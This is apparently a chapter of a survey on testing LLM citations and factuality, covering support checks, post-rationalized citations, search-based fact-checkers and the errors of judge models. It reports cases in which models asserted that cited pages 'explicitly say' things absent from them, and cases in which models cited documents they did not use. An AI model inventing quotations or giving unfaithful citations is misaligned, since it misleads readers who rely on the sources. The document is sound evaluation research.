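In about two-thirds of its explanations for the errors it missed, GPT-5 asserted that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there. One citation for a quotation about judging statements in context pointed to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a sentence that the page didn't contain. A persuasive explanation is therefore no evidence that the verdict is right. For direct quotations, a text search would expose most of these errors, since the quoted words were absent from the page in 92% of the cases that GPT-5 missed.

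Verma then added instructions to check quotations word for word and to judge the cited page instead of the general topic. This page-grounded prompt raised both the catch rate for wrong pages and the false-flag rate. The results for court opinions include:

| Model | Catch rate before | Catch rate after | False-flag rate before | False-flag rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 66.2% | 11.2% | 22.7% |
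| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations point to the wrong page. With the new prompt, GPT-4.1 would catch about 14 more of these errors but wrongly flag about 109 more sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch seven or eight more and wrongly flag about ten more. Verma concludes that the prompt makes models flag more citations overall without making them more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash but seems too harsh on Claude Opus 4.6, so it is worth testing such a prompt on the model that will do the checking.

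The errors were artificial, and some of the altered pages may support the point by chance. Three legal analysts agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time, but each judged only 23 citations from each collection. Real errors can also be subtler than a wrong page number. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal reports, assesses separately whether a report describes a source faithfully and whether the source supports the report's point. A report could accurately summarise a rule for large employers but cite it for a claim about all employers, an error that checking only the summary would miss.

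### Is yes or no enough?

Xu and colleagues object to judging citations only by whether the cited source supports the claim. In their example, an answer explains inertia and cites the script of a science-fiction film. The citation gets full marks because the script supports the statement, even though the system had also retrieved a better source. Conversely, a citation that supports half a statement may get no credit, even if no better source was available and a reader would still find it useful.

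Their alternative, CiteEval, gives the checker everything the system retrieved, along with the question and the full answer. The checker proposes changes, such as deleting a misleading citation or adding a more credible one, and rates the citations for each statement from 1 to 5. The automatic version's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the best support-based score. Three people rated each statement and agreed well, so graded ratings needn't be arbitrary.

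But the comparison favors CiteEval because the human raters followed its guidelines, which take redundancy and the credibility of sources into account. The support-based scores weren't designed to measure either. CiteEval also needs the pages that the system retrieved but didn't cite, which an outside tester of a commercial assistant usually can't get. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that users often see only the cited sources.

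A yes-or-no verdict also has a clear meaning. A rating of 3 could mean that half the claim lacks support, or that a poor source fully supports it, and these problems need different fixes. The film script is better given two verdicts, that it supports the statement and that it is a weak source. Partial support is worth recording even when the published score counts only full support, because the missing part may be the dose, date or exception that a reader relies on.

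## Testing whether the answer came from the source it cites

A model can state from memory that the library opened in 1912 and then cite page 1, which happens to give the same year. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*, and the support check can't detect it.

Some evidence suggests that models choose citations partly independently of the answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one, then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other to see which parts made it add a citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, and less on the part of the state that represented the answer.

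Authorship labels on documents can also change a model's citations without much effect on its answers. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues labelled the relevant documents as human-written and the irrelevant ones as AI-written, then swapped the labels. Llama 3's citation precision fell from 60% to 45%, while its share of correct answers fell only from 79% to 76%.

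### Changing what the model receives

Developers can easily change the documents in their own RAG system and compare the answers, but an outsider usually can't control which pages a commercial assistant receives.

A useful first test is to ask the model the question several times without any documents. If it still answers "1912", it can produce the claim from memory, and the other tests will be harder to interpret.

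Suppose an answer gives the year 1912 and cites page 1. To test whether the year came from that page, the tester deletes the page and regenerates the answer. If the year changes or the model declines to answer, page 1 probably mattered. If the answer is still 1912, the year could have come from the model's memory or from another passage. Answers vary by chance, so the tester should repeat the question several times with and without the page.

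The tester can alter a fact in the source, for example by changing 1912 to 1934 on page 1, and leave everything else alone. If the answer becomes 1934, the model took the year from the page in that run. If it stays at 1912 and still cites page 1, the year came from somewhere else. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) finds that models are less likely to follow a conflicting document when the original fact appeared often in training, which it estimates from Wikipedia page views. The wording of the prompt also matters, since "based on this document" and "based on your own knowledge" call for different answers, so the tester should keep the prompt that the real system uses.

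The tester adds a few words from the answer, such as "the Harrow Street library", to an irrelevant document without stating the claim itself. If the model then cites that document for the year the library opened, it is choosing citations by matching words.

### Scoring passages by their effect

A passage can influence an answer without changing its wording. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, therefore measure how the passages affect the probability of the answer. Their method has three steps:

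1. Split the supplied text into *d* parts, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of the parts and compute the probability *p* that the model would generate the original statement from the rest. Repeat this with other random selections.
3. Fit the equation log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*v*<sub>d</sub>, where *v*ᵢ is 1 if part *i* was kept and 0 if it was deleted.

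The weight *w*ᵢ is the score of part *i*. Suppose that keeping the sentence with the opening year raises *p* from 0.10 to 0.80. The left side of the equation then rises from about −2.2 to 1.4, so the sentence scores about 3.6. If the model can already give the year without that sentence, *p* might rise only from 0.78 to 0.80, for a score of about 0.1. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting method sets most weights to zero, which reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

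The scores can also reveal a misreading. A model might give 1912 as the opening year because a sentence on page 1 says that builders laid the foundation stone that year. The sentence doesn't support the answer, but it should still get a high score because the model used it.

ContextCite has to fit a new equation for every answer, which takes a lot of computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a reusable scoring model instead. A bigger obstacle is that models available only through a company's programming interface generally don't provide the probabilities these methods need, as *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out.

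Removal tests also have trouble with repeated facts. If two pages give 1912, deleting either one changes the answer little, so a test that removes one passage at a time will score both near zero. ContextCite deletes both pages in about a quarter of its runs, so it can divide the credit between them. Search often returns such duplicates. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found that, for half of the questions about facts that appeared on more than one page of a document, the top five search results included both the expected page and another page with the same fact.

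A model can repeat a claim from memory even after the tester removes the passage that contains it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests how well scores based on removing passages distinguish claims drawn from the passages from those drawn from memory. On its measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Removing one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and removing all the passages scored 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, tried on one of the models, scored 0.51, which is no better than chance.

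*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts removal scores to label each passage as used or unused. With *k* passages, it counts a passage as used if it accounts for at least 1/*k* of the total positive effect. Because these shares are relative, a passage gets 100% of the credit if removing it lowers the probability by a trivial amount and removing the others has no effect. A tester should also look at the size of the effect.

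### The experiment behind the 57% figure

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They used 1,444 real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. After the model answered, they copied a cited phrase, typically about four tokens long, into another document and ran the question again. For example, they added "Carl Weathers" to a page about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model gave the right name and cited the Nixon page along with two others.

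They tried three kinds of document and counted only the runs in which the original phrase reappeared in the answer.

| Document with the planted phrase | Runs counted | Planted document cited |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's summary overstates this result as "up to 57% of citations" lacking faithfulness. The 57% is the share of planted documents that the model cited in the worst of three conditions, so it doesn't measure what share of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. Including the runs in which the phrase didn't reappear lowers the figure to 39% (273 of 702). Command R+ also cited about three documents per statement, so it could add the planted one without dropping a good one.

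To check that the planted documents didn't contain the claim, the researchers gave the model each planted document it had cited, by itself. The model reproduced the statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it received documents it had originally cited. This suggests that most planted documents lacked the claim. But the model usually failed to reproduce the statement even from the original documents, so much of the variation had nothing to do with planting.

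Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found much lower rates in a later replication, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and required exactly one citation per sentence, so the planted document had to replace the original citation. This happened for 14% of claims on the question set that Wallat and colleagues used, 9% and 15% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 3% on web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

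Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model cited these documents when nothing had been planted in them, which the original study had not done. For documents from unrelated questions, the rate across the four models they tested was 0.2%, so the planted words caused almost all of the citations. Three search agents trained from the same base model were no more faithful. Their training had rewarded right answers without checking the citations.

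Both studies show that a few matching words can be enough for a model to cite a document. The evidence that the model answered from memory is weaker. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the words do appear in the planted document, so a model told to answer from the passages may just be following its instructions badly. They didn't check by hand how often this happened. The rates also depend so much on the model, the documents and the citation format that a tester should measure them on the system being tested.

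### Right answers with wrong citations

A model that cites the wrong passage may still have used the document. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models page images from 711 PDFs, averaging 41 pages each, and asked 1,897 questions. The models had to answer each question and mark the paragraph, table or image that contained the evidence. A response passed only if the answer scored at least 4 out of 5 and the marked evidence was good enough.

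| Model | Average answer score (of 100) | Right answer with right evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |

The first three models answered about equally well but differed widely in how well they located the evidence. In 35% to 52% of failures, the model marked the wrong page or the wrong item on the right page. Badly drawn boxes explain only 1% to 5% of failures.

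Ma and colleagues discarded questions that another model could answer without the documents, so many of the remaining right answers probably came from the PDF even though the model failed to show where. The researchers identified the essential evidence by hiding items from a preselected set one at a time and checking whether a strong model could still answer. This procedure could miss a copy of the fact elsewhere in the document, but a judge model could still give credit for citing it.

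*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) presents CiteControl, a benchmark that separates faulty citations from wrong answers. In one example, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", no citation could support the answer, so this is a *response failure*. If it gives the right date but does not cite the document about the capital, this is a *citation failure*.

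The benchmark therefore scores citations only for questions that the model answered correctly. On questions that require two to four documents, this restriction raised GPT-5.2's score for citing the necessary documents from 80.2% to 87.0%, and Qwen3-32B's from 62.5% to 76.1%. When one document was enough, GPT-5.2 cited the right one for every correct answer. When a question required several, models tended to cite the document that contained the final answer and omit those needed to reach it.

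CiteControl requires a model to cite the documents even when it could answer without them, so its results can't show where an answer came from. Buchmann and Gurevych expected citations to be worse for facts that were in the training data. Their findings were mixed when one document was enough, but citations for these facts were better on questions that needed several documents.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

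In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared systems that write citations along with the answer with systems that add them to a finished draft. They used Llama-3.1-8B for all but one method. They measured coverage, the share of reference citations that appear in the response, and correctness, which combines citation precision and recall.

| Test set | Coverage: while writing | Coverage: afterwards | Correctness: while writing | Correctness: afterwards |
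|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing the answer for most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most. In their human evaluation, the cited evidence supported every claim in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. However, the systems also differed in other ways, and retrieval often mattered more than the timing of citations. On FEVER, retrieval raised correctness from 27% to 77% when systems cited while writing.

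The FEVER row is also puzzling. Coverage, as defined, sounds the same as recall, but with a recall of 27%, correctness couldn't exceed 43%. Coverage and correctness must have been calculated differently, so the apparent trade-off between them is hard to interpret.

None of these measures tests whether the system used the source it cites, and on that the ranking of the two methods is reversed. Wallat and colleagues call citations added after the text is written unfaithful by design. A system that cites while writing can cite faithfully, but it doesn't always do so. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the citations are meant to help readers verify claims or to record how the system produced them.

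### When source use matters

A reader who only wants to verify the opening year can check whether page 1 is reliable and supports the claim. They don't need to know how the model produced the year.

Someone who maintains a system needs to know whether an answer came from the cited source, as well as whether the source supports it. Suppose a hospital's guideline lowers the maximum dose of a drug. An assistant that answered from memory may have passed every support check under the old guideline, because its memory and the document agreed. After the revision, it may keep giving the old dose while citing the new document. Altering the dose in a test copy would reveal this in advance. This test is especially useful here because it reproduces the change the maintainer is worried about, so nobody has to work out what happened inside the model. Someone repairing an error also needs to know whether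 the model used the source, since correcting a document won't help if the error is in the model's parameters.

### Facts that the model both knows and reads

The hardest case to test is a fact that is in both the model's memory and the cited page. If the model gives the same answer without the page, it didn't need the page, but it may still have used it when it was there. If the answer changes to match an altered page, the page can override memory, but that doesn't show which of the two produced the answer when they agreed. There may not even be a single origin, because both can raise the probability of the same words.

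Asking the model doesn't establish whether it used the source either. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four models for facts such as the capital of France, then asked whether the answer came from the document or their own knowledge. The models attributed the answer to the document when it named Paris, and to their own knowledge when the document was irrelevant. Removing or replacing the document after the answer never changed the report. But when the researchers copied in the internal state left over from answering the same question with a different document, the report changed every time. The report therefore reflects something about how the model processed the question and answer, but the experiments don't distinguish whether this is that the document contained the fact, that the model used it, or both.

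A tester can avoid the problem by using facts that can't have been in the model's training data. For one of their question sets, Buchmann and Gurevych replaced the real names in the documents with fictional ones. If a model correctly answers a question about an invented library, and can't do so without the document, the answer must have come from the document. This shows that the system can use its documents, but not that it does so for familiar facts, so questions about invented facts and familiar facts need separate scores.

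## Checking a claim against evidence beyond the cited source

Page 1, the cited source, supports the claim that the Harrow Street library opened in 1912, but the opening is dated 1921 in the city archive. A checker can find the error only by using evidence beyond the cited page.

A bad citation can also accompany a true claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, describes a report that gave the right price for Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, $35 billion, but cited a page that is on neither the live web nor the Wayback Machine. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) adds that citation checks skip claims without a citation, and that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Checking accuracy therefore requires looking for evidence beyond the cited source.

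### How a search-based check works

The checker first turns the claim into search queries. "When did the Harrow Street library open" is a better query than "Harrow Street library opened 1912", because the second favors pages that repeat the year being checked. The checker then reads the results and weighs them. A city record from the time should outweigh a web page written decades later. Finally, the checker gives a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence".

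If the results don't settle the claim, the checker searches again for whatever is missing. In FIRE, a method from 2025, the model either gives a verdict or writes another query after each search. The tester has to limit the number of searches, or the checker would keep looking forever for things like visitor figures that nobody has published. If the checker reaches the limit without finding anything, the right verdict is "not enough evidence" rather than "refuted".

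Search results are often about the right subject but broader or narrower than the claim. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) compares the evidence found for medical claims in four set-ups. Depending on the set-up, the evidence matched the claim's scope exactly in 7.5% to 27% of cases. In 56% to 72% it was too broad or too narrow, for example because it covered a whole class when the claim was about one member.

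### SAFE

Most later work follows the approach of SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE splits an answer into single facts, rewrites each to stand alone, and drops the irrelevant ones. For each remaining fact, a language model writes up to five Google queries, one after another, and decides whether the snippets in the results support the fact.

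Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's labels with those crowd workers had given to about 16,000 facts from the FActScore biographies. The labels matched for 72% of the facts. The researchers judged a random 100 of the roughly 4,500 disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the crowd workers.

The claim that SAFE beats human raters rests on those 100 cases. With a sample of that size, the true share of disagreements that SAFE got right could be anywhere from about 67% to 83%, so SAFE probably was right more often than the crowd workers when they disagreed. But the crowd workers judged the facts against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, so some of its advantage may come from better evidence. The sample also left out every fact on which SAFE and the crowd workers agreed and were both wrong.

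SAFE has done worse in later tests. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran it on two sets of long answers. It averaged 107 searches per answer but still accepted 64% of the unsupported claims in one set and 66% in the other.

### Fuller evidence and fewer searches

A search snippet gives a checker little text for judging a claim. In the tests reported in *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), snippets averaged 24 words, while the full pages averaged about 7,000. Their checker, FaStFact, downloads the pages and gives the model the passages that best match the claim. To save work, it first prompts the model for a verdict without search results, and searches only if that verdict is uncertain.

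Researchers tested several checkers on 400 answers that people had labeled claim by claim. The score, a variant of F1@K, is 0.792 when computed from the human labels.

| Checker | Score | Tokens used per answer |
|---|---|---|
| FaStFact | 0.780 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 4,480 |

The other checkers scored the answers much too high. FaStFact came within 0.012 of the human score, partly because its errors happened to largely cancel out. It scored biographies too high (0.677 against 0.522) and another group of answers too low (0.774 against 0.889). The average gap across the five groups is about 0.07. The annotators also appear to have worked by correcting FaStFact's own list of claims, which would favor FaStFact.

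Other researchers have worked on speed. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) note in *VeriFastScore* that older methods can take more than 100 seconds per answer. They trained a small model to extract and verify all the claims in one pass. Zheng and colleagues trained a model to group claims about the same person or thing, search only for groups where its confidence is low, and keep a short note of the evidence for checking later claims. Their checker, EAVer, needed about three searches per answer, compared with 16 for VeriFastScore. Both still accepted about 36% of the unsupported claims in the human-labeled set.

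Skipping the search is risky because models tend to accept plausible claims. On the same set, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42% of unsupported claims when it judged from memory alone, and GPT-4.1 accepted 61%. EAVer's confidence also didn't consistently match its accuracy. In the other set, its verdicts were right for 85% of claims when its confidence was high, 67% when it was moderate and 80% when it was low. Zheng and colleagues suggest that half-familiar claims lead to vague search queries, while obscure names lead to precise ones. A tester who wants reliable verdicts on individual claims should probably run the search every time.

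### Agents that check whole research reports

A research report can contain hundreds of claims, many without a citation. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to check 900 reports from nine commercial systems, part by part. The agent extracted statements with checkable details, such as numbers, dates and names, searched for evidence whether or not the report cited any, and labeled each statement right, wrong or unknown. Manus scored highest, with 82.3% of its statements labeled right.

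Huang and colleagues' checker, DeepFact-Eval, examines each source more closely. It reads the whole report to understand the claim, searches with several different queries and summarizes the documents it finds. It then uses follow-up questions to recover details from each document that the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, it starts another round. The researchers tested it on 621 claims from 15 reports, using GPT-4.1 as the underlying model for every checker.

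| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

About 60% of the test claims are supported, so a checker that approved everything would have beaten SAFE. SAFE's main error here was rejecting supported claims, the opposite of its error on ordinary answers. It rejected most of them because it tends to reject whatever its snippets don't confirm, and a single sentence seldom confirms a technical claim. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, accepted almost every claim that was on the right topic.

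The comparison may favor DeepFact-Eval, since experts settled the final labels partly by reviewing its verdicts. However, it also matched the existing labels on two older test sets 85% and 82% of the time. Cost is the bigger obstacle, since checking a report with 300 claims costs about $350 at $1.16 per claim, or about $63 if the claims are checked in groups of ten. People can't easily do the checking instead, because specialists with PhD-level training, working alone in their own fields, correctly judged only 61% of a set of claims with known answers.

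### Where models fail as fact-checkers

*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) compared 16 models at three stages: splitting a complex claim, collecting evidence, and giving a reasoned verdict. Judge models compared the output of two models at a time, and the researchers turned the results into chess-style ratings. They also measured how often each model gave the right verdict on 400 original claims and later variants of them.

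| Model | Rank over all stages (of 16) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 66.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12 | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 34.7% |

No single stage accounts for the failures. Models that did well at one stage mostly did well at the others. The ratings only compare models with one another, so they can't show which stage causes the most wrong verdicts. The models differed most in handling evidence, where 507 points separated the best from the worst, compared with 289 for splitting claims. In one published example, a judge model found that even o3 had listed evidence that the reference material didn't contain.

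The low accuracy may be due more to the set-up than to the models. The program searched for the whole claim, rather than letting the models write their own queries, and gave them only the title and snippet of the top result. The models had to answer "support" or "refute" and were told to treat a claim as incorrect if any part lacked support. A model that followed this instruction carefully would reject many true claims for lack of evidence, which could explain a score below the 50% expected from guessing.

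The experiment with reversed claims is more worrying. All 16 models gave the right verdict on 85 of the claims. When Lin and colleagues had a model rewrite these claims to mean the opposite, average accuracy fell to 68%. A checker that had established the facts should have done about as well on both versions. A tester can run the same experiment on any checker by negating a few dozen claims whose truth is known. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

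### Choices that change the verdict

*FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia as the source of evidence in SAFE. Its counts correlated with the original's at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported ones. But the questions came from LongFact, whose general topics Wikipedia covers well. Wikipedia may have nothing on a local library, so an answer about one could go from one true, one false and one undecided claim to three undecided claims. Testers should choose the sites before seeing the answers, so that they don't pick ones that give the verdict they expect.

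**Conflicting sources.** Page 1 gives the date as 1912, and the archive gives it as 1921. *MiroEval* (2026) gives such cases a separate "conflict" label. FaStFact also labels them but counts them as unsupported in the score, while ElementCheck records unresolved conflicts as "not enough information". *FactReasoner* (2025) instead calculates each claim's probability from how the retrieved texts support or contradict it and one another. For the library, a person can settle the conflict by checking where each source got the date. If that fails, "disputed" is a more useful verdict than "unsupported" because it shows the reader that there is evidence on both sides.

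**The date of judgment.** "The library draws 40,000 visitors a year" could be true when the system answers and false when the tester checks it a year later. It is fairer to judge such claims as of the date of the answer, which requires saving dated copies of the evidence. Evidence published later still counts if it shows that a claim was already false on that date. For example, the archive might publish records a month after the answer showing that the library opened in 1921. Dates inside a claim can also mislead the tester. Zheng and colleagues give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a page with both years can seem to confirm or refute the claim.

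**Claims without evidence.** In the library answer, the architect is right, the opening year is wrong and the visitor figure is undecided. Factual precision is 1/2 if the tester drops the undecided claim and 1/3 if the tester counts it against the answer. DeepResearchEval divides the number of right statements by the number of all statements, so the 17.7% of Manus's statements that weren't labeled right include unknown ones as well as wrong ones. Huang and colleagues also merge inconclusive claims with contradicted ones when they score checkers. Counting undecided claims against the answer makes sense if the system should state only what a reader can verify, but it gives a misleading estimate of how much is false. If testers publish the numbers of right, wrong and undecided claims, readers can calculate either figure.

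### Pages that repeat one another

Suppose nine local history sites copied the opening year from page 1. A search returns ten pages with 1912 and one archive record with 1921, and a checker that follows the majority will approve the false year. The ten pages are only one piece of evidence, because they all depend on the same mistake.

The checker should therefore count independent origins instead of pages. Shared wording, a shared odd detail or a link back to the same page all suggest copying. Publication dates can show which page came first. If the origin remains unclear, the checker can look for a source that couldn't have copied the web page, such as a newspaper from the year of the opening.

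AI-generated pages make it harder to find independent evidence. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran an AI-text detector on the pages that four AI search engines cited for questions about politics, health and the environment. The detector flagged about 16% of the unique sources, though such detectors make mistakes. A generated page may be accurate, but if its facts came from a language model, it can't independently confirm what another model says. A search could even return a published copy of the answer being checked as evidence for it. Checkers can prevent this by excluding pages that appeared after the answer, except new records from a primary source.

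### Scoring the quality of sources

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores the cited pages themselves. A judge model rates each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures: relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, layout, and the standing of its owner, author and web domain. The study covered 3,996 sources from 12 systems. GPT-5's sources scored highest, at 89 out of 100, and those of the other 11 systems scored between 78 and 83.

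Freshness had almost no correlation with the other measures, so a respected site isn't necessarily up to date. The judge model was also least reliable on freshness, where its ratings differed from those of two graduate students by 0.9 points on average, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 on the other measures. That comparison covers only 45 pages, which the researchers also used to choose the examples in the judge model's prompt, so its errors on new pages could be larger. One of the researchers is affiliated with Gensee, the company whose search tool came third.

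A quality score can help a checker decide which of two conflicting pages to look into first, but it can't replace the check. A page with a named author, a respectable publisher and a clean layout could still give a year with two digits swapped. A scanned page from an archive's register might score poorly on author and layout even though it has the right year.

### Checking for consistency without any source

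Some methods use no outside evidence. They ask the model the same question several times and look for disagreement, on the theory that the answers will vary more if the model has not learned the fact. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares each sentence of an answer with several other answers to the same prompt. A sentence is suspect if the other answers often contradict or omit its claim.

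*Semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures the disagreement. It first groups answers that mean the same thing, so "1912" and "it opened in 1912" count as one. In its simplest form, if a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

If five of ten answers give 1912, three give 1921 and two give 1934, *H* is about 1.03. If all ten give 1912, *H* is 0. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Those answers would score 1.10, the maximum for three answers, so the method would rightly flag them.

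Repeated sampling would miss the error in the library's opening year, because it measures only how widely the model's answers vary and doesn't compare them with the archive. A system that retrieves page 1 every time will answer 1912 every time, and the entropy of its answers will be zero. The same happens when a model has learned a popular misconception, because the error is its most probable answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their method to arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and exclude errors that a model has learned systematically. A model set to choose the most probable word every time will also give nearly identical answers, even when it is guessing.

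These methods can also flag sound answers. A model asked ten times to name one book by a prolific author could give ten different titles, all of them right. Disagreement therefore helps decide which claims to check first, but all of them still need checking. Asking several different models catches some of the errors that one model repeats, unless they all learned from or retrieved the same wrong page.

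## Measuring the errors of the checker

If all of a system's citations are sound but the checker wrongly flags one in ten, the published result will be that 10% of the citations are unsupported. A reported error rate therefore depends on both the system and the checker. In the TREC comparison described earlier, for example, GPT-4o was more lenient than the human assessors on the same sentences.

### Five checkers on the same citations

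In July 2026 Goo and colleagues had four openly available models answer research questions in three set-ups, one without retrieval and two based on the literature agents OpenScholar and PaperQA2. Five checkers then judged the citations. AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check attributions, gave the lowest rate of unsupported citations, about 3%, on the answers without retrieval. DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment classifier, gave the highest, about 18%. Part of this difference seems to come from the set-ups, since every checker's rate was a few percentage points higher for the agents' answers. For the answers without retrieval, the rates apparently ranged from about 3% to 14%.

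The researchers also tested the checkers on 208 human-labeled pairs, each made up of a scientific claim and a passage. The passage supported the claim in 137 pairs and did not in the other 71. *Recall* here is the share of supported claims that a checker accepts, so the false-flag rate is one minus recall. *Specificity*, or the catch rate, is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.

| Checker | Recall | Specificity (catch rate) | False-flag rate |
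|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% | 75% |

AttrScore-3B misses almost half of the unsupported claims, and DeBERTa-NLI rejects three-quarters of the supported ones. Goo and colleagues say that much of the rise from 3% to 18% comes from strict checkers rejecting sound citations.

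The checkers also disagree about which citations to flag. Three of them judged the same 300 citations, and the published percentages imply that AttrScore-3B flagged 13, GPT-4o 20 and DeBERTa-NLI 53. AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI had 9 flags in common. Their agreement on flags, measured as twice the shared flags divided by the two checkers' combined flags, was 2 × 9/(13 + 53), or 0.27. It was 0.30 for each of the other two pairs. Agreement on which citations to accept was above 0.90, but high agreement is expected when the checkers accept most citations.

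Some of this disagreement reflects a difference in strictness, since DeBERTa-NLI flagged more citations than AttrScore-3B, including most of the ones AttrScore-3B flagged. But AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers and had only 5 citations in common. A tester who repaired only the citations flagged by one of these two would miss most of those flagged by the other.

### Agreement between judge models

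Judge models can also agree with one another for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) had three judge models rate 108 answers about rare neuromuscular diseases, including for verifiability on a scale from 1 to 5. A third of the answers came from GPT-4.1 without source texts, a third from the same model with guideline texts, and a third from the researchers' own system, which attaches a PubMed number to its evidence.

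The three groups averaged 4.34, 4.58 and 4.59. Yet the answers from memory contained only two PubMed numbers, both for papers in unrelated fields. The judges had rewarded text that looked well referenced. The researchers then gave the judges the results of a PubMed lookup showing which cited papers existed and what they were about. The averages for the first two groups fell to about 1.4, while the third group's was 4.65.

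Agreement between the judges rose from −0.09 to 0.89 on *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the observed disagreement with what chance would produce:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings paired at random from the whole set. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and a negative value means the judges disagreed more than chance would predict.

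Alpha also depends on how much the ratings vary. If two ratings of the same answer differ 10% of the time and random pairs differ 50% of the time, alpha is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. If almost every rating is the same and random pairs also differ only 10% of the time, alpha is 0, even though the judges disagree no more often. In the first round, nearly all the averages were close to 4.5, which kept alpha low. With the lookup report, the answers got either very low or very high scores, so some of the rise in alpha comes from the wider spread.

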